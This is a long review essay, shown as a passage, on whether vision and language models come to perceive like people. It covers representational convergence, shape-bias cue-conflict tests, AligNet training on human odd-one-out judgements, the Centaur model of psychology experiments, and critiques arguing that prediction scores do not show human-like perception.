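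The highest score in this second comparison was only 0.16 out of 1, which means that lists of ten neighbours shared between one and two of them. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement. A formula in Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, gives a score of about 0.01 for two unrelated representations of 1,024 items. The overlap is therefore far above chance, but most of each list still differs.

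Gröger and colleagues also found that two artefacts had inflated some of the evidence for convergence. Measures that compare all distances at once give higher scores to models with longer lists of numbers, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, they shuffled the captions among the pictures, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced.

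The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also describes the link with performance as limited to nearest-neighbour overlap. So as models become more capable, they agree more on which items are close to one another, but not on how close. If the same is true of models and people, a designer could use a model to find which existing icon a new one most resembles, but the model's estimate of how strong the resemblance is would be less reliable.

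There is a philosophical dispute about what the models are converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the models align but objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between representations cannot settle what those representations represent.

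### Do people share the representation?

Models could converge on a shared representation and still differ from people, so the view must also assume that human perception lies near that representation. Huh and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that brains and networks face the same problem of extracting structure from the world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the assumption to predict that whatever pushes models towards the shared representation will also make them match brain activity better.

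Colour is a good test of this view because a language model trained only on text has never seen any. Abdou and colleagues found that the distances between colours in such models closely match the distances people perceive, and noticed that the match improved as the models grew. Huh and colleagues have since reproduced the first finding. Marjieh and colleagues reported that language models recover the structure of human similarity judgements in six sensory domains, including colour, pitch and taste.

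These results support using a language model as a proxy, but they are weaker evidence for convergence than they appear. People who can see wrote the text, so a model may learn human perception second-hand instead of arriving at it independently. Huh and colleagues partly answer this objection by obtaining roughly the same arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in photographs, without using text.

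### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known evidence against human-like vision in networks is the cue-conflict experiment. Ordinary photographs cannot show whether a network relies on shape or texture, so Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made images in which the two conflict for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018).

They began with 160 photographs of objects from sixteen categories and 48 pictures of textures. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the test classified correctly, so that failure to recognize the originals could not explain the results. They then used a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 new images, including one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

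People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of sixteen icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images. Shape bias is the share of shape-or-texture answers that went with shape:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The formula excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. If an observer answers "cat" to 30 such images, "elephant" to 30 and something else to 40, the shape bias is 50%. These excluded answers were common because many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

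People's shape bias was 95.9%. AlexNet, the oldest network, scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. ResNet-50 gave an image of a cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant.

This seems to count against the view, but its supporters can argue that the networks' task was too easy. All four had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and recognising texture was nearly enough to label them correctly. A network that could use only patches nine pixels square, far too small to show the outline of an object, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

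Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. The small-patch network reached only 10% accuracy on these images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79%, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Its architecture had not changed, so the texture bias must have come largely from the training data.

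Later work disputes how much the original scores show. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" in the images also carried colour and fragments of shape, which gave the networks extra information. It adds that the icons people clicked on were simple shapes, which may have made people more likely to answer by shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the outline of the second object is visible within the texture.

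*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports perhaps the most damaging result. Removing the conflicting texture from the background and leaving it only on the object raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had. Because the score can change this much without any change to the network, it is only a rough guide to how the network sees. The gap between 22% and 96% is probably too large for these flaws to explain, but differences of ten or twenty points between models deserve less weight.

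### What more data and training with text changed

By 2021, researchers could test the view on a much wider range of models. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 kinds of altered image, and produced the model-vs-human benchmark. The people made 85,120 judgements in a darkened laboratory. The models' training sets ranged from about one million images to nearly a billion.

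The best models now matched or exceeded human accuracy on most kinds of altered image. More training data made the most difference, newer architectures made less, and self-supervised training made little. Training networks to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes meant to fool them, raised shape bias but made the networks worse at handling ordinary distortions. Rotating the image by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by half. Training can therefore make a network more human-like on one measure and less so on another.

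A model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people on five kinds of images: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and cue-conflict images. It did not on the other twelve kinds, which included images with added noise or reduced contrast, and a large gap between models and people remained there.

On those twelve, models were often more accurate than people, which by itself limits how high κ can go. The split also exposes a gap in the argument from hard tasks, which gives a reason to expect models to share people's successes, but to share their errors only where those errors come from the solution itself, as when anyone who relies on outlines misreads a misleading one. When people fail because they can't see through noise in a fifth of a second, the argument gives no reason to expect a better model to fail in the same cases.

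Training with text seemed to help, but only in combination with a vision transformer. CLIP, a vision transformer that had learned from 400 million images with captions, came close to people on every measure, including error consistency. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain this, because a model called Noisy Student learned from 300 million images and beat people on accuracy but had poor error consistency. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on labels that CLIP had generated, but this did not make it more robust. Another ResNet-50, trained with CLIP's method, did very badly on altered images.

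On sketches, most models made the same errors as one another, whatever their architecture or training method, while people's errors formed a separate cluster. This fits poorly with the view that models and people are converging. Only a few models with very large training sets, such as CLIP, made errors that were less clearly separate from people's. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models resemble each other because they learn the same shortcuts from similar data. To support this, they found that two copies of one architecture trained on different data agreed less than two different architectures trained on the same data. Models may therefore agree because of what is in their shared datasets rather than what is in the world.

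### Shape bias after 2021

For a while, larger models perceived images more as people do. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported that its model, the largest vision transformer at the time, had a shape bias closer to that of humans than existing models had.

Vision-language models that answer questions in words were less human-like. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found that most had a shape bias between 53% and 74% when choosing from a list of categories, well above ResNet-50's 22% but far below the human 96%. Using a larger language model did not reliably raise the shape bias. Changing the wording of the prompt could move one model's score from 49% to 72% with little effect on accuracy, so whoever uses such a model as a proxy partly determines, through the prompt, how human-like it is. These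 models date from 2023 and early 2024, and their scores are weak evidence about the much stronger ones now in use.

According to Gavrikov and colleagues, the only models to have reached human levels were image generators turned into classifiers. This raised the possibility that learning to produce images, not just label them, leads to human-like vision. But Wolff and colleagues showed that blurring the input to an ordinary classifier reproduces part of the advantage, presumably because blur removes fine texture and leaves the outline.

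In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the training objective. They trained networks with the same architecture and data, varying only the balance between learning to label images correctly and learning to model what images look like. On all six comparisons with people, including shape bias and error consistency, the most human-like network used a mixture of the two objectives.

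Another approach is to train networks in a way that imitates how human sight develops. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks trained this way developed shape-based vision from between 0.28 and 1.5 million images, far fewer than CLIP's 400 million. Both results are compatible with the view that better training makes models' vision more human-like, but they count against the simpler view that larger models and more data are enough.

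### What would count against the view

If the view is right, better models should be more human-like even on measures that developers did not try to improve, and models trained in different ways should come to resemble people as well as one another. *VFA* (2024) makes an unusually specific forecast. People recognise objects using a band of detail about one octave wide, so the finest useful detail is about half the size of the coarsest. Networks use a wider band, but it narrows as they grow. Extrapolating this trend suggests that they will reach the human width at about 31 billion parameters.

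The view would be in doubt if more accurate models made errors less like people's, by more than the cap on κ can explain. There are already signs of this. The review of representational alignment by Muttenthaler and colleagues cites work in which better object-recognition models often matched human judgements less well. The view would also be in doubt if models kept converging with each other without becoming more like people, or if equally capable models differed widely in human-likeness, since performance would then be a poor way to choose a proxy.

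People who hold this view can answer any of these findings, as they can the early cue-conflict results, by saying that the task was still too easy. For ImageNet they had independent evidence, because the small-patch network showed that texture was nearly enough to do the task. Without such evidence, they could excuse any failure this way, and nobody could tell in advance which models were trained on a hard enough task to serve as proxies.

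## The view that models must be trained on human judgements

Developers who need a human-like model can train it on people's judgements instead of hoping that training on a hard enough task will make it human-like. Supporters of this approach accept that ordinary training makes models accurate, but argue that it misses part of the structure of human perception and that greater accuracy won't necessarily capture it.

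Image classifiers show how this can happen. ImageNet training penalises a network no more for mistaking a Dalmatian for a truck than for mistaking it for a poodle, so the network doesn't have to place Dalmatians nearer to poodles than to trucks. It usually does so anyway because dogs look alike, but it can place animals that look less alike far apart. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* describes a vision transformer that placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

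Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give a similar example from the odd-one-out task. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of the colour and texture of the background. Lampinen and Greff are on the team that developed AligNet, a method for teaching models the broad distinctions people make. The team argues that models capture fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, much better than broad relations, such as what a dog has in common with a fish.

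### How AligNet works

A large network fine-tuned directly on the 4.7 million odd-one-out choices in THINGS can fit them without learning anything that applies to other images, because the choices concern only 1,854 images. In the AligNet experiments, models fine-tuned this way nearly always became worse at classifying ImageNet photographs from a single example. They even matched people's choices on THINGS less well than models trained with AligNet did. AligNet avoids this problem by putting a second model, the teacher, between the human data and the model that a developer wants to improve.

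For the teacher, the researchers used SigLIP-So400m, a vision-language model that had learned to match pictures with captions. They left the network itself unchanged and learned only a linear transformation of its representations:

x′ = Wx + b

Here x is the list of numbers the network computes for an image, W is a matrix and b is another list of numbers. The transformation cannot add information that x lacks, but it can stretch some differences and shrink others. It could, for example, stretch the difference between animals and tools and shrink the difference between green and brown backgrounds.

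The researchers fitted W and b to the estimated probabilities of people's choices, so that the teacher would also learn where people disagree. A penalty kept W close to a uniform rescaling, which preserved most of the network's existing information about which images are near neighbours. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a human ceiling of 66.67%. Guessing gives 33.3%, so the teacher went from about a third of the way between chance and the ceiling to about 85%.

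The researchers then used the teacher in place of people to label new images. They ran the ImageNet training photographs through the teacher and sorted the results into clusters of similar images. From these clusters they drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher gave to each possible pair.

Finally, they fine-tuned other pretrained models, the students, to give the same probabilities as the teacher. For each triplet, the training procedure compares the teacher's probabilities p with the student's probabilities q and adds up the result over the three pairs:

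loss = Σ p × log(p / q)

The loss is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the teacher gives 40%, 33% and 27% for a knife, a table and a candelabra, and the student gives 95%, 2.5% and 2.5%. Both favour the knife, but the loss is about 1.15, so training makes the student less certain. Another penalty keeps the student's weights close to their original values. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), this fine-tuning takes several orders of magnitude less computing than retraining the models from scratch.

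### How closely the aligned models match people

The researchers collected a new set of odd-one-out judgements, called Levels, to test the students on both broad and fine distinctions. It contains the choices of 473 people, with five people judging each triplet. Coarse triplets show things from three different categories, fine triplets show three things from the same category, and boundary triplets show two things from one category and one from another.

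Before AligNet training, six of the seven models agreed with the most common human answer on 36% to 57% of coarse triplets. The seventh, a large ImageNet classifier, agreed on 35%, barely better than guessing. After training, all seven agreed on 66% to 69%. People agreed with one another 61.9% of the time.

The researchers scored each model against the majority answer of the five people, and each person against the majority answer of the other four. A model can therefore score above the human figure by giving the popular answer more often than individuals do, so a higher score doesn't mean that the aligned models surpassed people.

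The 61.9% is a useful reference point but not an upper limit, because a model that always predicted the majority would score 100%. The aligned models still disagreed with the majority on about a third of the coarse triplets. No model could realistically reach 100%, though, because some of those majorities were only three to two, and five other people might have reversed them.

The improvement was smaller on fine triplets. The original models scored between 41% and 63%, only somewhat better than on coarse ones, which suggests that they didn't capture fine distinctions especially well either. The aligned models scored between 59% and 63%, below the 65.9% agreement between people, and the best of them had scored the same before the training. Boundary triplets were easy for most models from the start, and all the aligned ones scored 93% or 94%. AligNet would help a designer more with predicting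 whether readers will tell two kinds of icon apart than with comparing versions of the same icon.

The aligned models also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. People tended to disagree more on triplets that took them longer to answer. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probability over the three answers. For the original models, the correlation between this uncertainty and people's response times on coarse triplets was between −0.01 and 0.18. After alignment, it was about 0.5 according to the paper's main text, but nearer 0.4 according to the supplement. Either figure is high enough to help a designer find comparisons that will make readers hesitate.

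Large vision-language models did fairly well without this training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced with stronger models, matched the majority on 61% of coarse triplets and 61% of fine ones. This was close to the aligned models' results on fine distinctions but below them on coarse ones.

Aligning models with human judgements about objects did little to make them match people on more basic kinds of perception. The AligNet study also used a benchmark in which people say which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original. Alignment changed the models' scores by less than two percentage points for every kind of distortion, and it lowered some of them. A developer of a video-quality score would therefore need human judgements of video quality.

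### How much of the gain came from human data

The teacher was a stronger model than most of the students, so they could have improved just by copying it. To test this, the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not been trained on any human choices. The table shows three students' scores on coarse triplets.

| Student model | Original | Teacher without human data | Teacher with human data |
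|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier (ViT-B) | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| Self-supervised model (DINOv2) | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| Vision-language model (SigLIP ViT-B) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

The classifier got almost two-thirds of its improvement without human data, but the self-supervised model became worse without it. Only the teacher with human data brought all three students to the same level.

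The researchers also looked for pairs of ImageNet photographs on which the two versions of the classifier disagreed most, and asked 49 people how similar the pictures were in content. People's ratings correlated at 0.64 with the version that had learned from human data and at −0.12 with the other. Because the pairs were chosen for maximum disagreement, the two versions seem to differ more often than they do, but when they do differ, people clearly agree more with the version that learned from human data.

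A simpler procedure skips fine-tuning and applies the teacher's kind of linear transformation directly to the student's own representations. This raised the vision-language model to 68.2%, practically the same as full AligNet training, but the classifier only to 41.0%. The vision-language model must already have contained the broad distinctions people make but given them too little weight. The classifier seems to have lacked them, at least in any form that a linear transformation could bring out. The claim that ordinary training leaves out human structure is therefore truer of some kinds of training than others, and learning from captions appears to supply much of that structure.

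Lampinen and Greff say that aligning models with human judgements also makes them better at vision in general. After AligNet training, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests of one-shot classification, in which a model sees one labelled example of each category. But the AligNet researchers found that student models improved nearly as much when their teacher was trained without human data, and they credit most of the gain to the teacher and the training method. Human data added a small but consistent benefit.

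Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, challenge the idea that human similarity judgements are needed. They found the direction in which a pretrained network's representations of images varied most, and split ImageNet in half along it. Splitting along the next two directions gave eight classes. They then trained new networks from scratch only to sort images into those eight classes.

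These networks' representations matched human similarity judgements on THINGS better than those of the same networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, even when these networks were trained on only 10,000 photographs. They also did better than every pretrained model in the comparison, which included large vision-language and self-supervised models but no AligNet models.

This result fits poorly with the view that hard tasks make models human-like, because sorting pictures into eight groups is far easier than sorting them into 1,000. It also suggests that a model can learn the broad distinctions people make without any data on which things people find similar.

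But the classes that worked drew on human knowledge. The most successful ones came from CLIP, which had learned from captions that people wrote. Another set, which worked nearly as well, combined three distinctions that Mehta and Bonner chose because they matter in human vision: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Classes based on raw pixels didn't work. Some human guidance may therefore still be necessary, though much less than AligNet uses. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that eight broad classes cannot account for people's ability to recognise specific things.

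### Where people look and how they disagree

Other researchers train models on the parts of a picture that people find informative. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used data from online games in which players reveal the parts of a picture that will help a partner recognise it. For animals, players mostly chose parts of the face, and for tools they chose the working parts, such as the blade of a shovel.

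Fel and colleagues made a similar map for each network by measuring how strongly each pixel affected its answer. They compared 84 networks with people on a scale where 100% means a network matches people as well as people match one another. The best network scored 38%, and more accurate networks tended to score lower.

They then trained networks both to classify images and to match the human maps. A vision transformer's score rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. The effect extended to a task that the training hadn't included, in which people and networks had to say whether a picture contained an animal when they could see only some of its important parts. The retrained transformer's accuracy rose with the amount visible much as people's did, unlike the ordinary version's.

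The maps are an imperfect guide to what people rely on. Players tend to choose the middle of a picture, and a single map averaged over all pictures matched people better than about half the networks did. In the larger of the two games, the partner was also a network, so players may have learned to reveal what helped a network.

Eye tracking avoids some of these problems. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on records of where people looked in photographs. The model's attention became more like people's on all five measures, with no loss of accuracy. A control model trained on the same records, but matched to the wrong photographs, improved less, so the benefit depended on where people looked in each picture.

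The same approach failed on a ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7% while its attention became less like people's. Fel and colleagues had succeeded with that architecture, so the problem probably lies in how Knights adapted the procedure. *ChartGaze* (2025) uses eye-tracking data to train a vision-language model to answer questions about charts correctly while attending to the parts that people looked at.

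A third kind of training data records how people's answers differ. Standard training gives every picture one correct label, even a picture so blurry that a third of people would say "dog" and the rest "cat". Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 tiny photographs, about 50 for each. They trained eight kinds of convolutional network to predict the spread of people's answers for each photograph.

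The networks trained on people's uncertainty were slightly more accurate than those trained on single labels when photographs were similar to their training images (84.5% instead of 83.5%). The gain was larger on the least similar photographs (51.4% instead of 49.4%). Their second guesses also improved, which is more relevant to their use as proxies. They were about 5% better at picking the two most common human answers, and much less confident when they were wrong. Artificial ways of spreading the probability across labels didn't match people's uncertainty as well. AligNet builds on this idea by training students on the teacher's probabilities instead of its single best answers.

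### Centaur

Centaur extends training on human responses from vision to psychology experiments in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025. They wanted one model that could predict what a person would do in any experiment that can be described in words.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers rewrote 160 experiments as text by hand. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains over ten million choices from about 60,000 people. The experiments cover memory, learning and various kinds of decision, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each transcript follows one person through a whole session, including the instructions, each choice and what happened next.

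The developers began with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left its weights unchanged and trained a small number of additional ones, which takes far less memory than adjusting the whole model. They scored the model only on how well it predicted the words that recorded a participant's choices, so it learned to predict what people did rather than how experimenters write instructions.

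To test Centaur on new people, its developers set aside the transcripts of some participants in each experiment and measured how much probability the model gave to each choice those people made. The average log-likelihood was −0.44 for Centaur, −0.58 for unmodified Llama, and −0.56 for the theories psychologists had designed for each kind of experiment. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice the person made. Centaur did better than the specialised theories in almost every experiment, though its average advantage was moderate.

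The developers also tested Centaur on three kinds of unfamiliar task. In one, they changed the story around a familiar experiment, so that participants travelled by magic carpet instead of spaceship. In another, people chose between three options, whereas the training data had only two. The last was a test of logical reasoning, a subject missing from Psych-101. Centaur predicted people's choices better than unmodified Llama in all three.

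These scores measure how well Centaur predicts a person's next choice after reading that person's real earlier choices. If someone has switched machines after every loss, Centaur can learn the habit from the transcript. A researcher who wants to replace participants completely has no earlier choices to provide, so these scores only partly support that use. The developers also report that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal representations more similar to human brain activity. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well but reject the conclusion that it works as the mind does.

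### Few people and few tasks

Human judgements are expensive to collect, and existing ones cover a narrow range of people and tasks. The THINGS choices came from online workers looking at pictures of single objects. All participants in Levels were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 50. Psych-101 can include only experiments that still make sense when written as text.

Supporters of training on human judgements reply that a teacher model can generate more labelled data. AligNet's teacher learned from 1,854 images and then labelled ten million triplets drawn from over a million photographs. Even a hundredth as many triplets would have kept most of the benefit for one-shot classification, so with a good teacher, a shortage of labelled examples need not be a serious obstacle.

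The teacher model labels more images, but its labels still depend on the judgements of the same THINGS workers. If those workers shared a way of grouping objects that other people don't, all ten million labels would repeat it. The AligNet paper acknowledges that judgements may differ between individuals and cultures, and that its models ignore how context affects similarity. It also expresses the hope that future models will learn from human knowledge without copying human flaws. Such a model would be a better vision system but a worse proxy for people, because a proxy used to check designs has to reproduce human mistakes.

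The teacher may not fill gaps in the original data either. In tests on images from a single category, AligNet training clearly improved the match with people for animals and cars. For fruit, vegetables and furniture, the kind of training made little difference. The researchers suspect that THINGS contains too few of these objects. If they are right, a designer whose material looks nothing like the images in THINGS will still have to collect new human judgements.

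## The view that matching behaviour does not show human-like perception

Some researchers expect harder tasks to make models human-like, and others train models on human judgements. Both groups rely on evidence that models' responses match people's. Sceptics accept many of these matches but deny that they show human-like perception.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that a network could predict people's answers, or even their brain activity, and still be a poor model of how they see. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin, who point out that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock although the two work quite differently inside.

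### Features that go together

Bowers and colleagues object to the usual way of testing networks, which they call a prediction-based experiment. Researchers show a large, varied set of images to a network and to people or monkeys, then compute one score for how well the network predicts the human or monkey responses. The images differ in shape, colour, texture and size at once, so researchers can't tell from the score which of these the network used. In a controlled experiment, researchers vary one factor and hold the others constant.

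The two kinds of experiment can use the same images. Brain-Score includes data from model-vs-human, which has separate conditions for photographs, edge drawings, silhouettes and so on. But Brain-Score averages a network's results over all the conditions, which discards information about what the network relies on.

Malhotra and colleagues showed that a network can classify photographs very differently from a person. They added a single pixel, or a small cloud of pixels, that indicated each photograph's category. The networks learned to classify the photographs by the pixels instead of the objects, even when a person could barely see the pixel.

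Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether a network that relied on such a shortcut could still resemble a brain. They trained one on photographs with patches of pixels that gave away the category, and compared its similarity matrix with one from recordings of monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The match depended on where they put the patches. When categories that IT represents as similar had patches close together, the layout reproduced IT's pattern of similarities, and the network matched IT as well as networks trained on ImageNet and on the same photographs without patches.

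The researchers had to choose the layout deliberately, and stray pixels are unlikely to correlate with brain activity by chance. But texture and shape do correlate in nature, so a network that represents a cat's fur could predict the responses of a brain that represents the cat's outline.

Other findings make high scores hard to interpret. Untrained networks, which can't recognise anything, often predict brain responses fairly well. Elmoznino and Bonner found that networks whose representations vary along more dimensions predict brain responses better, whatever their training or number of units. This may simply be because the statistical fit has more dimensions to use. Rankings also depend on the data. One network was in the top ten on one Brain-Score test of the early visual cortex and outside the top 110 on another.

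### What controlled experiments found

In controlled experiments, networks have often differed sharply from people. Baker and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet could name some silhouettes, which suggests they used shape. But the networks did much worse when the outline was jagged, and better when the researchers rearranged the silhouette's parts. People show the opposite pattern because they rely more on overall shape than on local stretches of outline.

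In another experiment, on crowding, people find it harder to judge whether one short vertical line is slightly to the left or right of another when a square surrounds the pair. Adding more squares alongside makes the judgement easier again, apparently because the squares form a group and the lines stand apart from it. Standard networks do not show this improvement, so a designer who used one to predict whether a row of boxes would make a small mark harder to read could get the wrong answer.

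These differences might come from training, which is how supporters of harder tasks would explain texture bias. To test this, Malhotra and colleagues taught people and networks to sort unfamiliar objects that could be told apart either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. People relied on shape and could not learn some of the other features at all, while networks relied on the other features. Even a ResNet-50 that had already learned to rely on shape did this, including when the researchers let only the last of its 50 layers change. The reliance on shape it had learned from one set of images did not carry over to the next.

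Bowers and colleagues also doubt that training networks to classify pictures would ever produce human vision. People use vision to grasp objects, find their way and reason about what they see, and it did not evolve for classification alone. This is a reason to expect differences between the networks and human vision, but it doesn't establish how large they are.

The networks in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, and most were trained only on ImageNet. Current vision models are far more capable, so they may not fail in the same ways. The argument about confounded features doesn't depend on those particular failures, because it applies to any model that researchers judge only by its score.

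### The replies

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article together with replies from other researchers. In one reply, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, who helped build Brain-Score, say that the critics have no better model to offer. They argue that a theory of vision should apply to any image, whereas the models psychologists build for single phenomena cover a "near-zero fraction of image space". One such model, JIM, recognises objects from their parts and the relations between the parts. It reproduces people's sensitivity to those relations but works only on simple line drawings.

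DiCarlo and colleagues also began turning the critics' examples into Brain-Score tests. Some networks fell within the range of the human data on the first test, which concerned the overall arrangement of a shape. Two other examples came from papers that had tested networks without collecting human responses for comparison. Three more involved human measurements, such as reaction times, for which there was no standard way to derive predictions from networks. The critics' list is therefore less conclusive than it looks, although one successful test is limited evidence.

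Golan and colleagues argue that neural networks are a language for expressing theories, not a single theory. A failed experiment counts against one network, and researchers can respond by building another, as they did when they developed new training methods after the discovery of texture bias. Yovel and Abudarham point to a controlled experiment that networks pass. People find faces disproportionately hard to recognise upside down, and networks trained on faces show the same effect, which older hand-built models did not. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) also defend networks as a general framework for psychology, one that can cover human cognition broadly while still addressing individual phenomena.

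Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agree that networks often rely on different strategies from people, and report that the problem is growing as networks become larger and more accurate. They propose to fix it with better training data and learning algorithms. They therefore accept most of the critics' evidence without giving up on networks, a position close to that of researchers who train models on human judgements.

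In their response, Bowers and colleagues say that they never proposed abandoning networks. They object that the field rewards prediction when it should seek explanation. Even if a network predicted every response perfectly, its predictions would not explain how it made them. The theory of evolution explains a great deal but makes few precise predictions. Wichmann and colleagues want both prediction and explanation, because they think an explanation that predicts nothing can't be trusted either. The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both want networks tested in controlled experiments, but they disagree about how much weight to give a high prediction score before then.

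### Can researchers tell which model is right?

Tal Golan, who led one of the replies defending networks, later helped produce the best quantitative support for the critics' main point. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) ran a model recovery test on the odd-one-out task, using artificial choices from known networks.

They started with 20 vision networks of different designs and fitted each to 4.5 million human choices from THINGS. The fitting used a linear transformation similar to the one in AligNet. If X is a table with one row of numbers for each of the 1,854 images, the fitted similarities between images are:

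S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

If a network represents each image with 1,000 numbers, the matrix W has a million adjustable weights. As in AligNet, a penalty keeps W close to a uniform rescaling.

The fitted similarities give a probability for each possible choice, and the researchers drew artificial responses from these probabilities. They adjusted how evenly each network spread its probabilities until its responses were only as predictable as people's, with a ceiling of 67.8%.

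Next, they used one network in place of the human participants. They generated a set of artificial choices from it, then fitted the original, unfitted versions of all 20 networks to those choices. They selected the network that best predicted further choices about new images. If the method works, this should be the network that generated the data. They repeated the procedure 30 times for each of the 20 networks, which gave 600 simulations for each dataset size.

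With a few thousand choices to learn from, the method picked the right network less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With 100,000 choices, a typical size for a smaller study, it was right less than 50% of the time, and even with 4.2 million it stayed below 80%. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, its accuracy levelled off near 70%.

The method was also unreliable on an easier question, which was what kind of training the true network had received. The researchers grouped the 30 networks by whether they had learned from labels, from images alone or from images with text. The winner came from the same group as the true network in 73.7% of simulations. A study using this method to find which kind of training makes models human-like would therefore have a fair chance of naming the wrong kind.

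The errors were systematic. One version of CLIP often ranked first on data that other networks had generated, so even if it ranked first on real data, it might not be the best match. This problem applies only to comparisons that refit the models. It does not affect CLIP's error consistency on model-vs-human, because that benchmark uses each model's answers unchanged.

### Why fitting hides the differences

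The two learners that judged coloured marks help to explain these errors. Suppose one network weights differences in hue three times as heavily as differences in lightness, another does the reverse, and people weight hue twice as heavily as lightness. Before the networks are fitted to human choices, they will often pick different marks as the odd one out. Relative to lightness, fitting shrinks hue by a third in the first network and multiplies it by six in the second. Both then weight hue and lightness 2 to 1 and give identical answers, so comparing those answers with human choices, however many, could not reveal which network was more like people before fitting.

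This explains why two networks might match the data equally well, but in the simulations the wrong network often matched it better. The penalty on W probably accounts for some of this. Suppose the second network, after fitting, generates the artificial data. The researchers then refit its original version, which needs a sixfold change to reproduce those answers, and the penalty discourages large changes. The first network needs only a small change, so it can get closer to those answers than the refitted second network does.

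Avitan and Golan's results fit this account. Networks were harder to recover from their own data when their similarities had changed most during fitting, or when their fitted representations varied along many dimensions. Differences in the number of adjustable weights don't seem to be the cause, because recovery did not improve when the researchers reduced every network to 500 numbers per image.

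Fitting the networks less, or not at all, makes them easier to tell apart, but they then predict people's choices much less well. With the full transformation, several networks came close to the human ceiling on the real THINGS data, and none was significantly better than all the others. Researchers who want the highest score will therefore choose the full transformation, which is the least useful method for finding out which network is most like people.

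A recovery rate of nearly 80% from 20 candidates is still far better than guessing, and the exact figure depends on which networks are in the set. But the simulations were easier than real research in one respect, since the true model was always among the candidates, and no network in a real comparison is the human visual system. Avitan and Golan also studied only one behavioural task, so their figures don't measure how serious the problem is for brain recordings.

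Some researchers suggest testing networks on images chosen so that the networks give different answers, placing tighter limits on how networks are fitted to human data, and building networks that need less fitting.

### The dispute over Centaur

The same argument has arisen over Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on transcripts of psychology experiments. Its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, praise the dataset and the effort behind it but conclude that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". They argue that a theory of cognition must propose mechanisms, such as how a memory fades or how a reward changes the next choice, and that Centaur proposes none.

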